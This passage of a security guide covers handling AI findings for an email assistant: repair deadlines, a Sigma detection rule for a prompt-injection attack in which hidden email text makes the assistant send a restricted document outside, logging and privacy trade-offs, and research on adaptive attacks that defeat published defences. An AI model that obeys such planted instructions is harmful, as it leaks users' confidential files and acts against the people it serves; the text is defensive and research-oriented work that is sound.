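AI is also lengthening the queue of flaws awaiting repair. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing to let large technology companies use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software before attackers did. Over 99% of the flaws the model had found by then were still unpatched. Anthropic had found most of them in the preceding weeks, so the figure isn't a repair rate. These were flaws in ordinary software, but the engineers who fix them are often the same people who would change an AI product's permissions or mail rules.

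Setting a deadline doesn't give engineers more time for repairs. Suppose the email assistant's provider confirms 12 findings a month, three of them urgent, and its engineers can close 10. Each repair takes about three days, so if they always take urgent findings first, they finish all three within nine days, even if the three arrive together. They can then close only seven of the nine less urgent findings, so that queue grows by two a month. After seven months it holds 14 findings, and a new one has to wait two months. If the SLA gives less urgent findings 60 days, the provider will start missing it at about that point and will keep missing it every month while findings arrive faster than engineers can close them.

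Now an automated tool reports 70 more real weaknesses in one week, none of them urgent. At seven a month, those alone would take ten months to repair.

The provider can hire engineers, find one repair that closes several findings, or set no deadline for some findings. CISA chose the last option when it let agencies leave some flaws until the next upgrade, which covered 60% of the flaws at one agency. This is better than setting a 60-day deadline that everybody knows will be missed, because engineers who see one deadline missed every month soon stop taking the others seriously.

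### Do deadlines reward the wrong behaviour?

Critics of repair deadlines argue that people will meet them by changing the paperwork. Under FedRAMP's table, for example, a Class C provider can extend its deadline for an N4 weakness from 4 days to 64 by deciding that the weakness is "not likely exploitable", without changing the product. Closing a finding early also improves the statistics immediately, and the weakness may not resurface until the next test.

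FedRAMP warns that providers who regularly rate weaknesses as not likely exploitable without careful thought are more likely to suffer an attack through one of them, and that doing so recklessly or deliberately will harm their certification. In the first case, it takes an attacker to expose the bad rating. For an AI weakness, that might take a long time, since a provider can truthfully point to 28 failed attempts out of 40.

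Owners have an incentive to lower a rating to get a later deadline, but a lower rating is sometimes justified. FedRAMP wants providers to get more time by making a weakness less harmful, for example by switching off outside mail for an agency. A rating in the register should therefore go down only if the entry records a change in the product or new evidence, and someone other than the owner agrees. Knox similarly calls a weakness "not likely exploitable" only on positive technical evidence, and the lack of a public exploit isn't enough.

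The retest already makes it difficult to close findings early, but old ratings should also stay visible. FedRAMP requires providers to report past and current N-ratings and the time of each reduction, so an agency could notice if half of a provider's downgrades happened the day before a deadline. The email assistant's provider could check its own register for the same pattern in an afternoon.

Deadlines tempt people to cheat, but without them a finding could sit in the register for a year. At the slowest organisations in Cobalt's data, half of the high-risk findings are still open after eight months, even though those organisations paid for the testing. The best compromise seems to be a short deadline for limiting the harm and a longer one for the full fix. The short deadline protects customers and is easy enough to meet honestly, which removes much of the reason to cheat.

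### A sample SLA for AI findings

Two of the deadlines can't depend on the finding's rating, because they apply before anyone has rated it. The provider confirms every report within two days of its arrival and evaluates it within five. If a report contains real customer data, the provider must do both the same day.

The remaining deadlines are illustrative, are in calendar days, and assume a Class C provider with an exploitable, internet-reachable weakness. The two middle columns reflect the main difference between AI findings and ordinary ones. Engineers can correct Finding 16's faulty permission check directly, but Finding 14 needed a new design.

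| N-rating | Limit the harm | Full fix, ordinary code | Full fix, needs a redesign | Retest after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 7 days | 30 days | 5 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 14 days | 90 days | 7 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 30 days | 120 days | 14 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 90 days | 180 days | 14 days |
| N1 or N0 | No fixed date | Next major release | Next major release | Next scheduled exercise |

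The deadlines in the first column and the two full-fix columns run from evaluation. The first column follows FedRAMP, and all the fixed dates in the full-fix columns fall within FedRAMP's 192-day limit. Under this SLA, the owner of Finding 14 would have had until 16 February to limit the harm and until 13 May to put the new design live. The provider missed the May date by 33 days. It could have met the February date by switching off outside mail, which takes a few hours.

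## How does a finding become a detection rule?

The attack behind Finding 14 still worked at least some of the time from February to June 2026, and the provider needed to know whether anyone was using it. The temporary acceptance of 12 March, for example, would end early if a real attacker tried the method, but nobody would know without an alert. The email assistant's blue team used the recordings of the 40 attempts to build one, and had it working 17 days after the exercise.

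### Choosing a trace that survives rewording

The blue team first lists the traces of a successful attempt: the hidden text in the email, a search for a document the employee never mentioned, the opening of that document, and a message to an outside address.

An attacker can easily change some of these traces. Microsoft's *Detecting and analyzing prompt abuse in AI tools* (2026) warns that subtle differences in phrasing can manipulate a model "while leaving no obvious trace", so the wording of the hidden text is a poor sign of an attack. The invisible formatting is a slightly better sign, but marketing emails often hide preview text in the same way. A search that the employee didn't ask for would be an excellent sign, but to detect one, software would have to work out what the employee wanted.

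The later steps of the attack are a more dependable basis for a rule. However the email is worded, an attacker who wants a document has to get the assistant to open it and send it somewhere. Employees ask for both every day, but the assistant rarely reads a stranger's email, opens a restricted document and writes to a new outside address in one session. An attacker can still avoid this pattern, for example by using a business partner's mailbox, but that takes more work than rewriting a sentence.

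### What the logs have to contain

A rule can only test what the logs contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own activity, offers a common format for AI logs in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Each model call, document search and tool call gets its own record, called a span.

| What to record | Use for Finding 14 | Treatment in the conventions |
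|---|---|---|
| Session | Connects the email, the document and the outgoing message | Conversation ID, required when available |
| Prompts and replies | Show the analyst what the model received and wrote | Off by default |
| Retrieved sources | Identify the document | Off by default; a document's ID and relevance score, but no sensitivity label |
| Tool calls | Show what the assistant did, and to whom it wrote | Tool name recommended; arguments and results off by default |
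| Model version | Shows whether an update changed the behaviour | Model requested, and model that answered |
| System prompt version | Shows whether an edit changed the behaviour | Full text off by default; no version number |

With the default settings, the log for Finding 14 would show that the assistant searched some documents and sent an email, but not which document or to whom. Thousands of ordinary sessions would look the same. The provider had already switched on the optional fields, which is how the blue team found all 40 attempts. The rule also depends on whether the document is restricted and whether the outside address is new. Both facts are still missing from the log, so the engineers add them.

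The log also has to identify the people involved. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that the conventions identify the agent that ran but not who authorised it to act. Grzelak and colleagues recommend "composite identities", which link an agent's action to the person it is working for. Every tool call the email assistant makes should therefore include the employee's account as well as the agent's name.

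Guardrails, the filters and policy checks around a model, should record every decision, including when they let something through. Otherwise, the blue team can't tell whether a filter missed an attack or never received it. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* describes a standard field for evaluators' scores and explanations, which could also hold a filter's decision.

The conventions are still in development, and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now contains only a notice that they have moved to a separate repository. Existing tools are supposed to keep using the older field names unless someone opts in to the new ones. Two parts of the same product could therefore log the same event under different field names, and a rule written for one name would miss events logged under the other and produce no error.

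A company that buys its assistant depends on what the supplier records. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot lists the agent and model versions and the files, emails and other resources that the assistant accessed, with their sensitivity labels. It also includes a thread ID, so a rule can group events from the same conversation.

### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

Many of these fields are off by default because they can contain private information. Employees ask an assistant about pay disputes and medical appointments, and the email assistant's log would also contain messages from outsiders who never agreed to use the product. OpenTelemetry gives developers three options: record no content, record it with everything else, or store it separately and put only a reference in the log. It recommends separate storage for live products with a lot of data or sensitive data, because the company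 can then restrict access to the text while analysts keep access to the rest of the log.

Microsoft keeps full Copilot prompts and replies out of the audit log. Investigators have to get them through separate compliance tools, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. Soto gives two reasons for this in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. Prompts can contain personal or confidential information that administrators shouldn't see, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could search the log for company secrets.

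The rule for Finding 14 avoids much of this problem because it doesn't need any text. It uses the session, the tool names, the document's label and yes-or-no facts about the addresses. An analyst investigating an alert will also need the recipient's address, which is personal information too. It could show that an employee has written to a recruiter or a trade union, but it reveals far less than the message would.

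The analyst will sometimes also need the text to see whether the employee asked for the document. A reasonable arrangement is to keep the event records for 180 days, as Microsoft does for its audit logs of other companies' AI applications, and the text for 30 days in a separate store. Analysts can open the text only for a session that has raised an alert, or with a manager's approval, and the store logs each access.

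The drawback is that an attack might raise no alert and be discovered only in the third month, when the emails are gone. Keeping all the text longer would help with that investigation, but it would also give an attacker much more private mail to steal. For most customers 30 days is probably better, though a bank that has to reconstruct old incidents may want longer.

### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Catches | Misses | Typical false alarm |
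|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Known attack phrases, even when the attack fails | New wording, other languages and encoded text | A security newsletter that quotes an attack |
| Trained classifier | Rewordings that resemble its training examples, even when the attack fails | Unfamiliar styles, and wording that an attacker has already tested against it | A harmless email full of blunt instructions |
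| Planted marker data | Any theft that touches the fake data, by any route with monitoring | Thefts that touch only real data | A curious employee who opens the fake file |
| Sequence of actions | Any wording that leads to the same steps | Failed attempts, and thefts by another route | Ordinary work that has the same steps |

Rules that match text patterns are the easiest to write. Splunk, a log analysis company, publishes a rule that detects stock phrases for telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. The rule covers tools connected to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. It is known to raise false alarms on training material about prompt injection and on user reports that quote an attack.

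fr0gger's *NOVA*, an open-source framework that is still in beta, goes beyond fixed phrases. One rule can combine keywords, a test for similar meaning and a question for a language model to answer about the prompt. The last two can catch some rewordings, but the rule's author has to set a threshold for each, and the model that answers the question can make mistakes or be a target itself. A plain keyword list would age quickly, because every new attack run on the email assistant is likely to find more wordings.

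A classifier is a model trained to tell attacks from ordinary text. For Copilot, Microsoft logs its classifiers' verdicts in two fields, one for attacks in the user's own prompt and one for attacks in material Copilot has read. For a malicious file, the log includes a reference to the file. TechInformed notes that Microsoft advises investigators to treat a positive jailbreak verdict as a potential signal rather than a confirmed attack.

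Guardrail verdicts can be more useful when a rule counts them. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User*, a rule for Amazon's model-hosting service, fires when the same user has more than one guardrail violation. This works for jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. In Finding 14 the users are the victims, so the rule would attribute the violations to them, and an attacker who sent one email to each of 1,000 employees might never trigger it. The email assistant's rule should count violations by email sender.

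Planted marker data needs the fewest resources of the four to run. The provider adds a few fake documents to a customer's files, with the customer's consent, and raises an alert whenever the assistant sends one out. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send these files, so there are very few false alarms. Suppose 1% of the files are fake and each leak takes a file at random. A single leak would have a 1% chance of triggering the alert, but the 300 leaks from a 1,000-email attack would have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once (1 − 0.99^300). An attacker who asks for the merger contract by name could trigger the alert only if one of the fakes was also called a merger contract.

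Sequence rules look for several events in a fixed order. Datadog's *Sequence* describes them as a way to detect attacks with several stages that share something, such as a user or a computer. Datadog also recommends a simpler method, which is to look for sudden changes in the number of tool calls. This would probably detect a mass attack on the email assistant but miss the theft of one contract.

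For Finding 14, a sequence rule is the best main alert because the attacker can't avoid it by rewording the email. However, it does not detect the 28 failed attempts, because the assistant never sent the document. The blue team therefore keeps the classifier's verdicts in the log as an early warning and plants fake documents as a backup.

### A rule for Finding 14

Log products use different query languages, so a rule written for one may not work in another. Sigma, an open-source format, reduces this problem. According to APNIC's *Sigma* (2021), it consists of a rule language, a public collection of more than a thousand rules, and a tool that converts rules into different products' query languages. SigmaHQ's *Sigma Correlation Rules Specification* (2024) adds rules that connect several events.

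The blue team's rule has one part that describes the sequence and three that describe its steps. The field names are simplified, and a real rule would use the names in the provider's log.

```yaml
title: Outside email, restricted document, mail to new address
status: experimental
description: Possible theft through hidden text in an email (Finding 14)
date: 2026-02-20
correlation:
  type: temporal_ordered
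  rules:
    - reads_outside_email
    - opens_restricted_document
    - sends_to_new_address
  group-by:
    - session_id
  timespan: 1h
falsepositives:
  - Employee sends a restricted file to a new customer
level: high
---
title: Assistant reads an email from outside the company
name: reads_outside_email
logsource:
  product: email_assistant
detection:
  selection:
    tool: read_mail
    sender_is_outside: true
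  condition: selection
---
title: Assistant opens a restricted document
name: opens_restricted_document
logsource:
  product: email_assistant
detection:
  selection:
    tool: search_documents
    document_label: restricted
  condition: selection
---
title: Assistant asks to send mail to a new outside address
name: sends_to_new_address
logsource:
  product: email_assistant
detection:
  selection:
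    tool: send_mail
    recipient_is_outside: true
    recipient_is_new: true
  condition: selection
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `title`, `description`, `date` | Tell the analyst what the alert is about, which finding it belongs to and how old the rule is |
| `status: experimental` | The rule may still produce many false alarms |
| `type: temporal_ordered` | All the steps have to occur, in the order given |
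| `rules` | The three steps, by name |
| `group-by: session_id` | The steps have to belong to the same session |
| `timespan: 1h` | The steps have to occur within an hour |
| `falsepositives` | Harmless events that are known to match |
| `level: high` | How urgently an analyst should look at the alert |
| `---` | Separates the parts of the file |
| `name` | Lets the first part refer to a step |
| `logsource` | The log to search |
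| `selection` | The values that an event must have; all of them have to match |
| `condition: selection` | The step matches when an event fits the selection |

By default, none of the three steps raises an alert on its own. If the first step did, almost every session would raise one, because almost every session includes an outside email. For the same reason, that step does little to reduce false alarms. The rule includes it mainly to show the analyst which emails came before the leak.

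The one-hour limit is a compromise. The whole attack took less than a minute in the exercise, and a shorter limit would produce fewer false alarms. But it could also miss an attack in which hidden text makes the assistant wait until the employee's next request. An attacker who can make the assistant wait until the next session will evade this rule, which is another reason to fix Finding 15, the weakness in the assistant's memory.

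The rule's last step matches the assistant's request to send a message, whether or not the message is sent. After the approval step goes live in March, the rule will therefore still fire when an employee rejects the message, which may be the first sign of an attack on the whole company.

Converting the rule can change what it matches. AlphaSOC, a security monitoring product, supports Sigma rules for events that occur together but not for events in a fixed order. Without the order, the rule would also match a session in which an employee wrote to a new customer before reading outside mail and opening a restricted file. SigmaHQ also warns that some products count time in fixed blocks. An attack that starts at 9:59 and ends at 10:01 then falls into two different hours, and a one-hour rule misses it.

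### Testing the rule on attacks and ordinary work

The blue team runs the rule on the exercise log, which contains 12 leaks, and gets one alert. The red team had used the same outside mailbox for every attempt, and the engineers had counted an address as new only if the assistant had never written to it. After the first leak, the mailbox was no longer new. A real attacker could have exploited the same mistake by first getting the assistant to send a harmless reply.

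The engineers change the definition so that an address counts as new if nobody at the customer's company has ever written to it without the assistant. The rule then fires on all 12 leaks. An attacker can still get round it by persuading an employee to reply without the assistant, but this takes time and leaves messages that the analyst can find.

The blue team next tests the rule on the 150 other successful prompts from the attack run. Suppose it fires on 135 of them, or 90%. In the other 15 cases, the assistant sent a private file that nobody had labelled as restricted. The team could catch these too by removing the label condition, but that would cause many more false alarms. Or it could ask customers to label more of their files, which is slow but also helps other protections.

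The team keeps the logs of all these attacks with the rule and repeats the test whenever someone edits the rule. Splunk's *M365 Copilot* is a similar public example, with logs from a simulated attack in September 2025 and a list of the detection rules tested against them.

Testing for false alarms takes far more data. If the rule raises no alarms on the 200 ordinary tasks from the retest, dividing 3 by 200 gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the false alarm rate. For a product with 100,000 sessions a day, that could mean 1,500 false alarms a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 ordinary sessions without a false alarm.

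The blue team therefore runs the rule on a week of live traffic, about 700,000 sessions, without sending alerts. An early draft without the condition about new addresses matches 7,000 sessions, or 1%. The finished rule matches 70, or 0.01%. Someone has to look at all 70, because a real attack could be among them. They all turn out to be ordinary work, such as a lawyer sending a draft to the other side's new solicitor or a recruiter sending an offer to a candidate who wrote in that morning.

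### Why a 1% false alarm rate is far too high

A rule that detects 90% of attacks and is wrong about only 1% of ordinary sessions sounds good. But attacks are rare, so even a small share of the ordinary sessions can far outnumber them. This is the base-rate problem. The share of alerts that are real is:

share real = (attacks × detection rate) ÷ (attacks × detection rate + ordinary sessions × false alarm rate)

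Suppose 10 of the 100,000 daily sessions are attacks. The last column assumes that an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert.

| False alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real | Analyst time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 100 | 8% | 18 hours |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 10 | 47% | 3 hours |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the provider would need 21 analysts working eight-hour days, and fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. The analysts would soon start closing alerts without reading them. If the rule caught all 10 attacks instead of nine, the share of real alerts would still be only 1%. The condition about new addresses made far more difference because it cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%.

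Ten attacks a day is also a pessimistic guess. If there is one attack a month, even the better rule produces about 300 false alarms for each real one. The analysts can cope with ten alerts a day, but they may go weeks without seeing an attack, so the provider should occasionally run a test attack without telling them.

A second signal can help sort the alerts. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of attack emails and 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the rule's. Requiring both signals would reduce false alarms from ten a day to one every ten days, but would also reduce detection from 90% to 72%. It is safer to keep every alert and put those with both signals at the top of the queue. The mistakes probably aren't fully independent anyway, since a pushy email from a new customer could easily trigger both.

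Other ways of reducing noise also need care. Samir Bousseaden, writing for Elastic, describes rules that show an alert the first time it appears within a set period, such as five days, and rules that keep only alerts seen on a few computers. The first method would work well for a new sender who triggers Finding 14's rule. The second could hide a mass attack, because an email to 1,000 employees would produce the same alert on hundreds of accounts.

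### What an analyst does on an alert

Microsoft's playbook for investigating AI incidents starts with who used the system, when, and which service was involved. The analyst then looks at what the system accessed, and only afterwards at how signals such as a classifier's verdict fit with the other evidence. This order helps prevent the analyst from treating a flag as proof.

For Finding 14, the analyst opens the session and notes the employee, the document, the recipient and the outside emails that the assistant had read. If the transcript shows that the employee asked for the file and named the recipient, the alert is a false alarm and the review takes a few minutes. If it doesn't, the analyst asks the customer's security staff to phone the employee rather than send an email, which the assistant might read.

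If the employee knows nothing about the message, the analyst blocks the recipient's address and switches off outside mail for that customer's assistants. The analyst then searches every other mailbox for the same sender and similar messages, and removes them before anyone asks for a summary. The analyst also saves the session's text before the 30 days run out, tells the customer which document was sent, and adds the email to Finding 14 as evidence of a real attack. The risk owner then has to reconsider the temporary acceptance.

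These instructions should be part of the rule, so that a new analyst on a night shift can follow them. Elastic's published rule *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* is a good example. It detects when someone deletes or changes a guardrail on Amazon's model-hosting service. It includes steps for finding out who made the change and whether they had approval, then for restoring the guardrail and disabling the person's access key. The query matches every successful update, including one that makes a guardrail stricter, so the analyst has to read what changed.

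Published rules also list known false alarms. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) warns that people testing a new model may trigger it, and Splunk's *M365 Copilot Jailbreak Attempts* mentions security professionals and academics who discuss AI's limits. Excluding these people from a rule creates a gap. If the email assistant's blue team stopped alerts for the sales department, which often writes to new addresses, an attacker could avoid the alerts by emailing that department.

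### When to block and when to alert

The rule for Finding 14 can't stop a leak because it reads the log after the event. Elastic's guardrail rule, for instance, runs every five minutes, but the assistant can send a document in seconds. To block the message, engineers have to build the same condition into the product so that the product checks it before sending.

Blocking makes sense when a false alarm is a minor inconvenience and the harm being prevented is hard to undo. Nobody can reliably recall an email, and at a 0.01% false alarm rate only about ten employees a day would have a legitimate message held until they confirmed the recipient, so blocking is worthwhile here. The early draft of the rule would have held up messages from about 1,000 people a day, and customers would have demanded a way to turn it off.

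An alert is better than a block when the evidence is weaker or the action might be urgent. An administrator who loosens a guardrail at midnight may be an attacker, but may also be repairing a filter that has started to reject every customer's mail. When a classifier flags an email, an alert or a log entry is better unless the classifier is very rarely wrong, because blocking a legitimate email could lose a customer's order. Alerts are also invisible to attackers. When the product blocks messages, an attacker can rehearse on a private account, see which ones are blocked, and adjust the next one.

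### Why a rule does not close a finding

Even a perfect alert doesn't fix the weakness. Suppose an attacker's 1,000 emails would leak 300 documents, spread evenly over a three-hour morning. If the analyst switches off outside mail 20 minutes after the first leak, about 33 documents will already have leaked. The rule and the response have prevented almost 90% of the leaks, but the owner still has to fix the weakness to prevent the rest.

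The alert therefore counts as a partial mitigation at most, and only when someone is there to respond. If the attack comes on a Sunday and the analyst sees the alert on Monday, all 300 documents leave. The register should link the rule to Finding 14 without changing the finding's status, because the provider closes findings only after full mitigation or remediation and a passed retest. If an alert were enough to close a finding, an owner with a deadline could ask for one instead of a repair, and the blue team would gradually accumulate alerts for attacks that still succeed.

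### Reviewing and retiring the rule

The rule goes live on 27 February with a version number and a named owner on the blue team. After a month of manageable alerts, its status changes from "experimental" to "test", Sigma's term for a mostly stable rule that may still need small adjustments.

A rule that never fires may be broken, or there may have been no attack to detect. To check that the rule still works, a script runs the attack on a test account once a week and confirms that an alert arrives. This would reveal a renamed log field or a missing document label within days. The blue team also reviews the rule every three months and whenever the product changes.

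The June redesign is such a change. During the retest, the red team uses a forwarded email to get a document out, and the rule doesn't fire. Its first step looks for an outside sender, so it misses the forwarded email, as the original repair did. The blue team changes that step to look for the mark that the corrected repair puts on all outside text.

The blue team also updates the second step to ignore files that employees choose by hand and cover only documents that the assistant found by itself. The redesign is supposed to stop the assistant from finding documents by itself, so any alert now means that the repair has failed. The team therefore raises the alert level to "critical" and also sends the alert to the finding's owner.

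The rule should stay active after Finding 14 is closed, because a later release could accidentally reopen the route. The blue team can retire the rule if the provider permanently removes the assistant's ability to send outside mail, or if a broader rule catches everything this one does. Before switching to a broader rule, the team runs both rules on the stored attack logs to check that it does. The team then marks the old rule as "deprecated" and records which rule replaced it.

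## How can anyone tell whether the programme makes an AI system safer?

By the end of 2026, the email assistant's provider can point to closed findings, a working alert and a tidy register. These show that people did the work, but not that a determined attacker would find it harder to get a document out than in February. Researchers have studied part of this question by using a red team's successful attacks to update a defence and then attacking it again.

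### When more attacks produced a weaker defence

He and colleagues published the most direct experiment in November 2026. They compared two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, both language models that learn by trial and error to write injections. Both tools attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each tool's working attacks. They then tried three new kinds of attack on both copies, using 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated jobs for agents in areas such as banking and travel.

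The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most successful of the three attacks hijacked it on 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, in which the model imitates good answers.

| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
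|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trial and error | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trial and error | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but only one of the gaps is large. On Llama the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671), so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of size. Even the large gap, 19 against 11, could be luck. Fisher's exact test puts the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide at about 0.11. The experiment is good evidence that a bigger collection doesn't reliably make a better defence, and weaker evidence that it makes a worse one.

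The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. The researchers chose them because simple attacks on these tasks had already worked against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often an attack would succeed on an ordinary task. They used only 40 because two of the three attacks could make about 250 attempts on each task.

He and colleagues think repetition is at least part of the cause. An attack tool that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, earns a reward each time the trick works, so the tool keeps using it. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the tool could satisfy its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same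 prompt injection thousands of times* that a buyer who hears that a product has faced thousands of successful attacks may fairly wonder how many were the same one.

### A reward for new techniques

PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built, gives the attack tool a bonus for using a new technique. One language model describes how each successful attack works. Software condenses the descriptions into a list of techniques and rebuilds the list every 25 training steps. Another language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how fully the listed techniques explain each new attack:

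bonus = success × (1 − score)

Success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A working attack gets no bonus if the list fully explains it, and a bonus of 0.6 if its score is 0.4. A failed attack gets nothing, however original it is.

With this bonus, the tool found 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either rival. Training on PIPETTE's attacks also gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four setups, between 2.5% and 20%, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The researchers don't claim that variety explains the whole improvement, because the tools also differed in how they sampled attacks, and nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgements.

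The full system also changes the retraining so that the agent learns to check, before each action, whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether the planned action serves the user's request. On 420 AgentDojo test cases, five kinds of fixed attack succeeded 0.5% of the time on average against the retrained Qwen3-4B, down from 33%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%.

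Adaptive attacks did better, succeeding between 0% and 10% of the time on the 40 hard tasks across three models. The 10% was for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on which the same attack had succeeded 92.5% of the time before the retraining. However, the attacks came from a small model with 4 billion parameters, whose instructions didn't explain how PIPETTE works.

The retraining had little effect on ordinary work. Of 97 tasks with no attack, Qwen3-4B completed 60 before retraining and 63 after, Llama completed one more after, and two larger models each completed one fewer. Chance could easily explain differences this small. Under attack, however, the larger Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task less often after retraining, in 35 or 36 of 40 cases, depending on the attack, down from 39.

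### What developers report about their own products

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for a live product, a browser with an agent that clicks and types for the user. An attacking model writes an injection, receives a simulation of how the agent would respond, and revises the text. In one case, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks, released it to all users and strengthened the safeguards around it. The post gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much these changes helped.

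*GPT-Red*, which OpenAI published the following July (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes training an attacking model against several defending models at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for each valid success, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing the user's task. In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses made it vary its methods. The narrow range of attacks is the same problem that He and colleagues found with far less computing power, which makes their explanation more believable.

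OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. In scenarios that were not part of the training, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the model failed against 0.05% of direct injections, in which the user types the attack. Both figures come from the attacker that helped to train the model, so a different attacker might succeed much more often.

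Wallace and colleagues made some of their tests harder by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and testing it on the stronger half. They also excluded all coding tasks from this part of the training. On the withheld attacks and tasks, the model resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. These results are less impressive than the 0.05% figure, but they are a better guide to what happens when an attacker tries something new.

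Comparing GPT-5.6 with older models can't isolate the effect of the attack training, because OpenAI changed many other things between versions. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, which comes closer to isolating that effect, defenders trained against a learning attacker ended up more resistant than defenders trained against a fixed one. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected, but its summary gives no figures for this.

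A team that retests a system only by replaying old attacks can badly overestimate how much it has improved, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They trained Google's Gemini 2.5 to resist attacks of the kind that had worked on earlier versions, then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The training helped less against new attacks developed for Gemini 2.5 itself. One method still succeeded 94.6% of the time in a test involving calendar events, down from 100%, and 53.6% of the time in a test involving email, down from 99.8%.

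These tests covered the model alone, without the product's other safeguards. Adding a warning to the end of the prompt cut the 94.6% to 6.2%, although Shi and colleagues suspect the warning suits their simple test and might fail against a multi-step attack. Gemini 2.5 matched other top models on a public leaderboard, so its ordinary performance doesn't seem to have suffered.

New attacks aren't always stronger than known ones. Shi and colleagues tried three attack methods on eight defences, and in 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the unprotected model worked better than attacks developed against the defence. This is a good reason to keep the known variants in a retest.

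In April 2026, Google described a continuing version of this work for Workspace, its office software, in which staff look for new attacks, catalogue them and build defences. daily.dev's *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, a short summary of the post, adds that a tool for expanding new attacks into training data raised the amount of data by 75%. Given the PISmith result, it matters how many new techniques the added data contains.

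### How much the score depends on the attacker

Developers of defences usually report low attack success rates. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of whose developers had reported rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mainly used known methods, such as having a language model repeatedly revise an attack based on the results. The difference was that they adjusted the attack to each defence and gave it plenty of computing power.

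*AutoDojo* (2026) shows the same effect when every attack gets the same number of runs against the target. Against a defence called DataFilter, the best of four earlier attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, while AutoDojo's succeeded 33.4% of the time. A company that had tested with only the earlier attacks could honestly have reported 5.7%. The gap was much smaller against Progent, which restricts an agent's tools, where the rates were 5.1% and 7.7%.

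The next table shows how the same defences performed in different studies. PIGuard is a filter that classifies incoming text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. Meta-SecAlign is a model trained to ignore injected instructions.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 3.3% (He and colleagues) | 28.0% (*AutoDojo*); 71% (Nasr and colleagues) |
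| MELON | 3.9% (He and colleagues) | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% (He and colleagues) | 12.5% (He and colleagues); 96% (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Gemini 2.5's own training | 18% (Shi and colleagues) | 94.6% in the calendar test (Shi and colleagues) |

The studies used different models and tasks, so the gaps aren't due to the attacker alone. In PIPETTE's tests, for example, the best adaptive attack succeeded against the unprotected Llama model on only 17.5% of tasks, possibly because a weak model often fails at the attacker's task too. But the Meta-SecAlign row is a good reason for caution about PIPETTE's figure of 10% or less, because someone with a stronger attacking model might get a much higher one.

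An unsuccessful attack, like a clean retest, proves little. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". In their own tests, they deliberately assumed an attacker with large resources and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so a defence that failed might still stop an attacker with fewer resources. But attacks aren't always expensive. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful attack against an unprotected version of Gemini 2.0.

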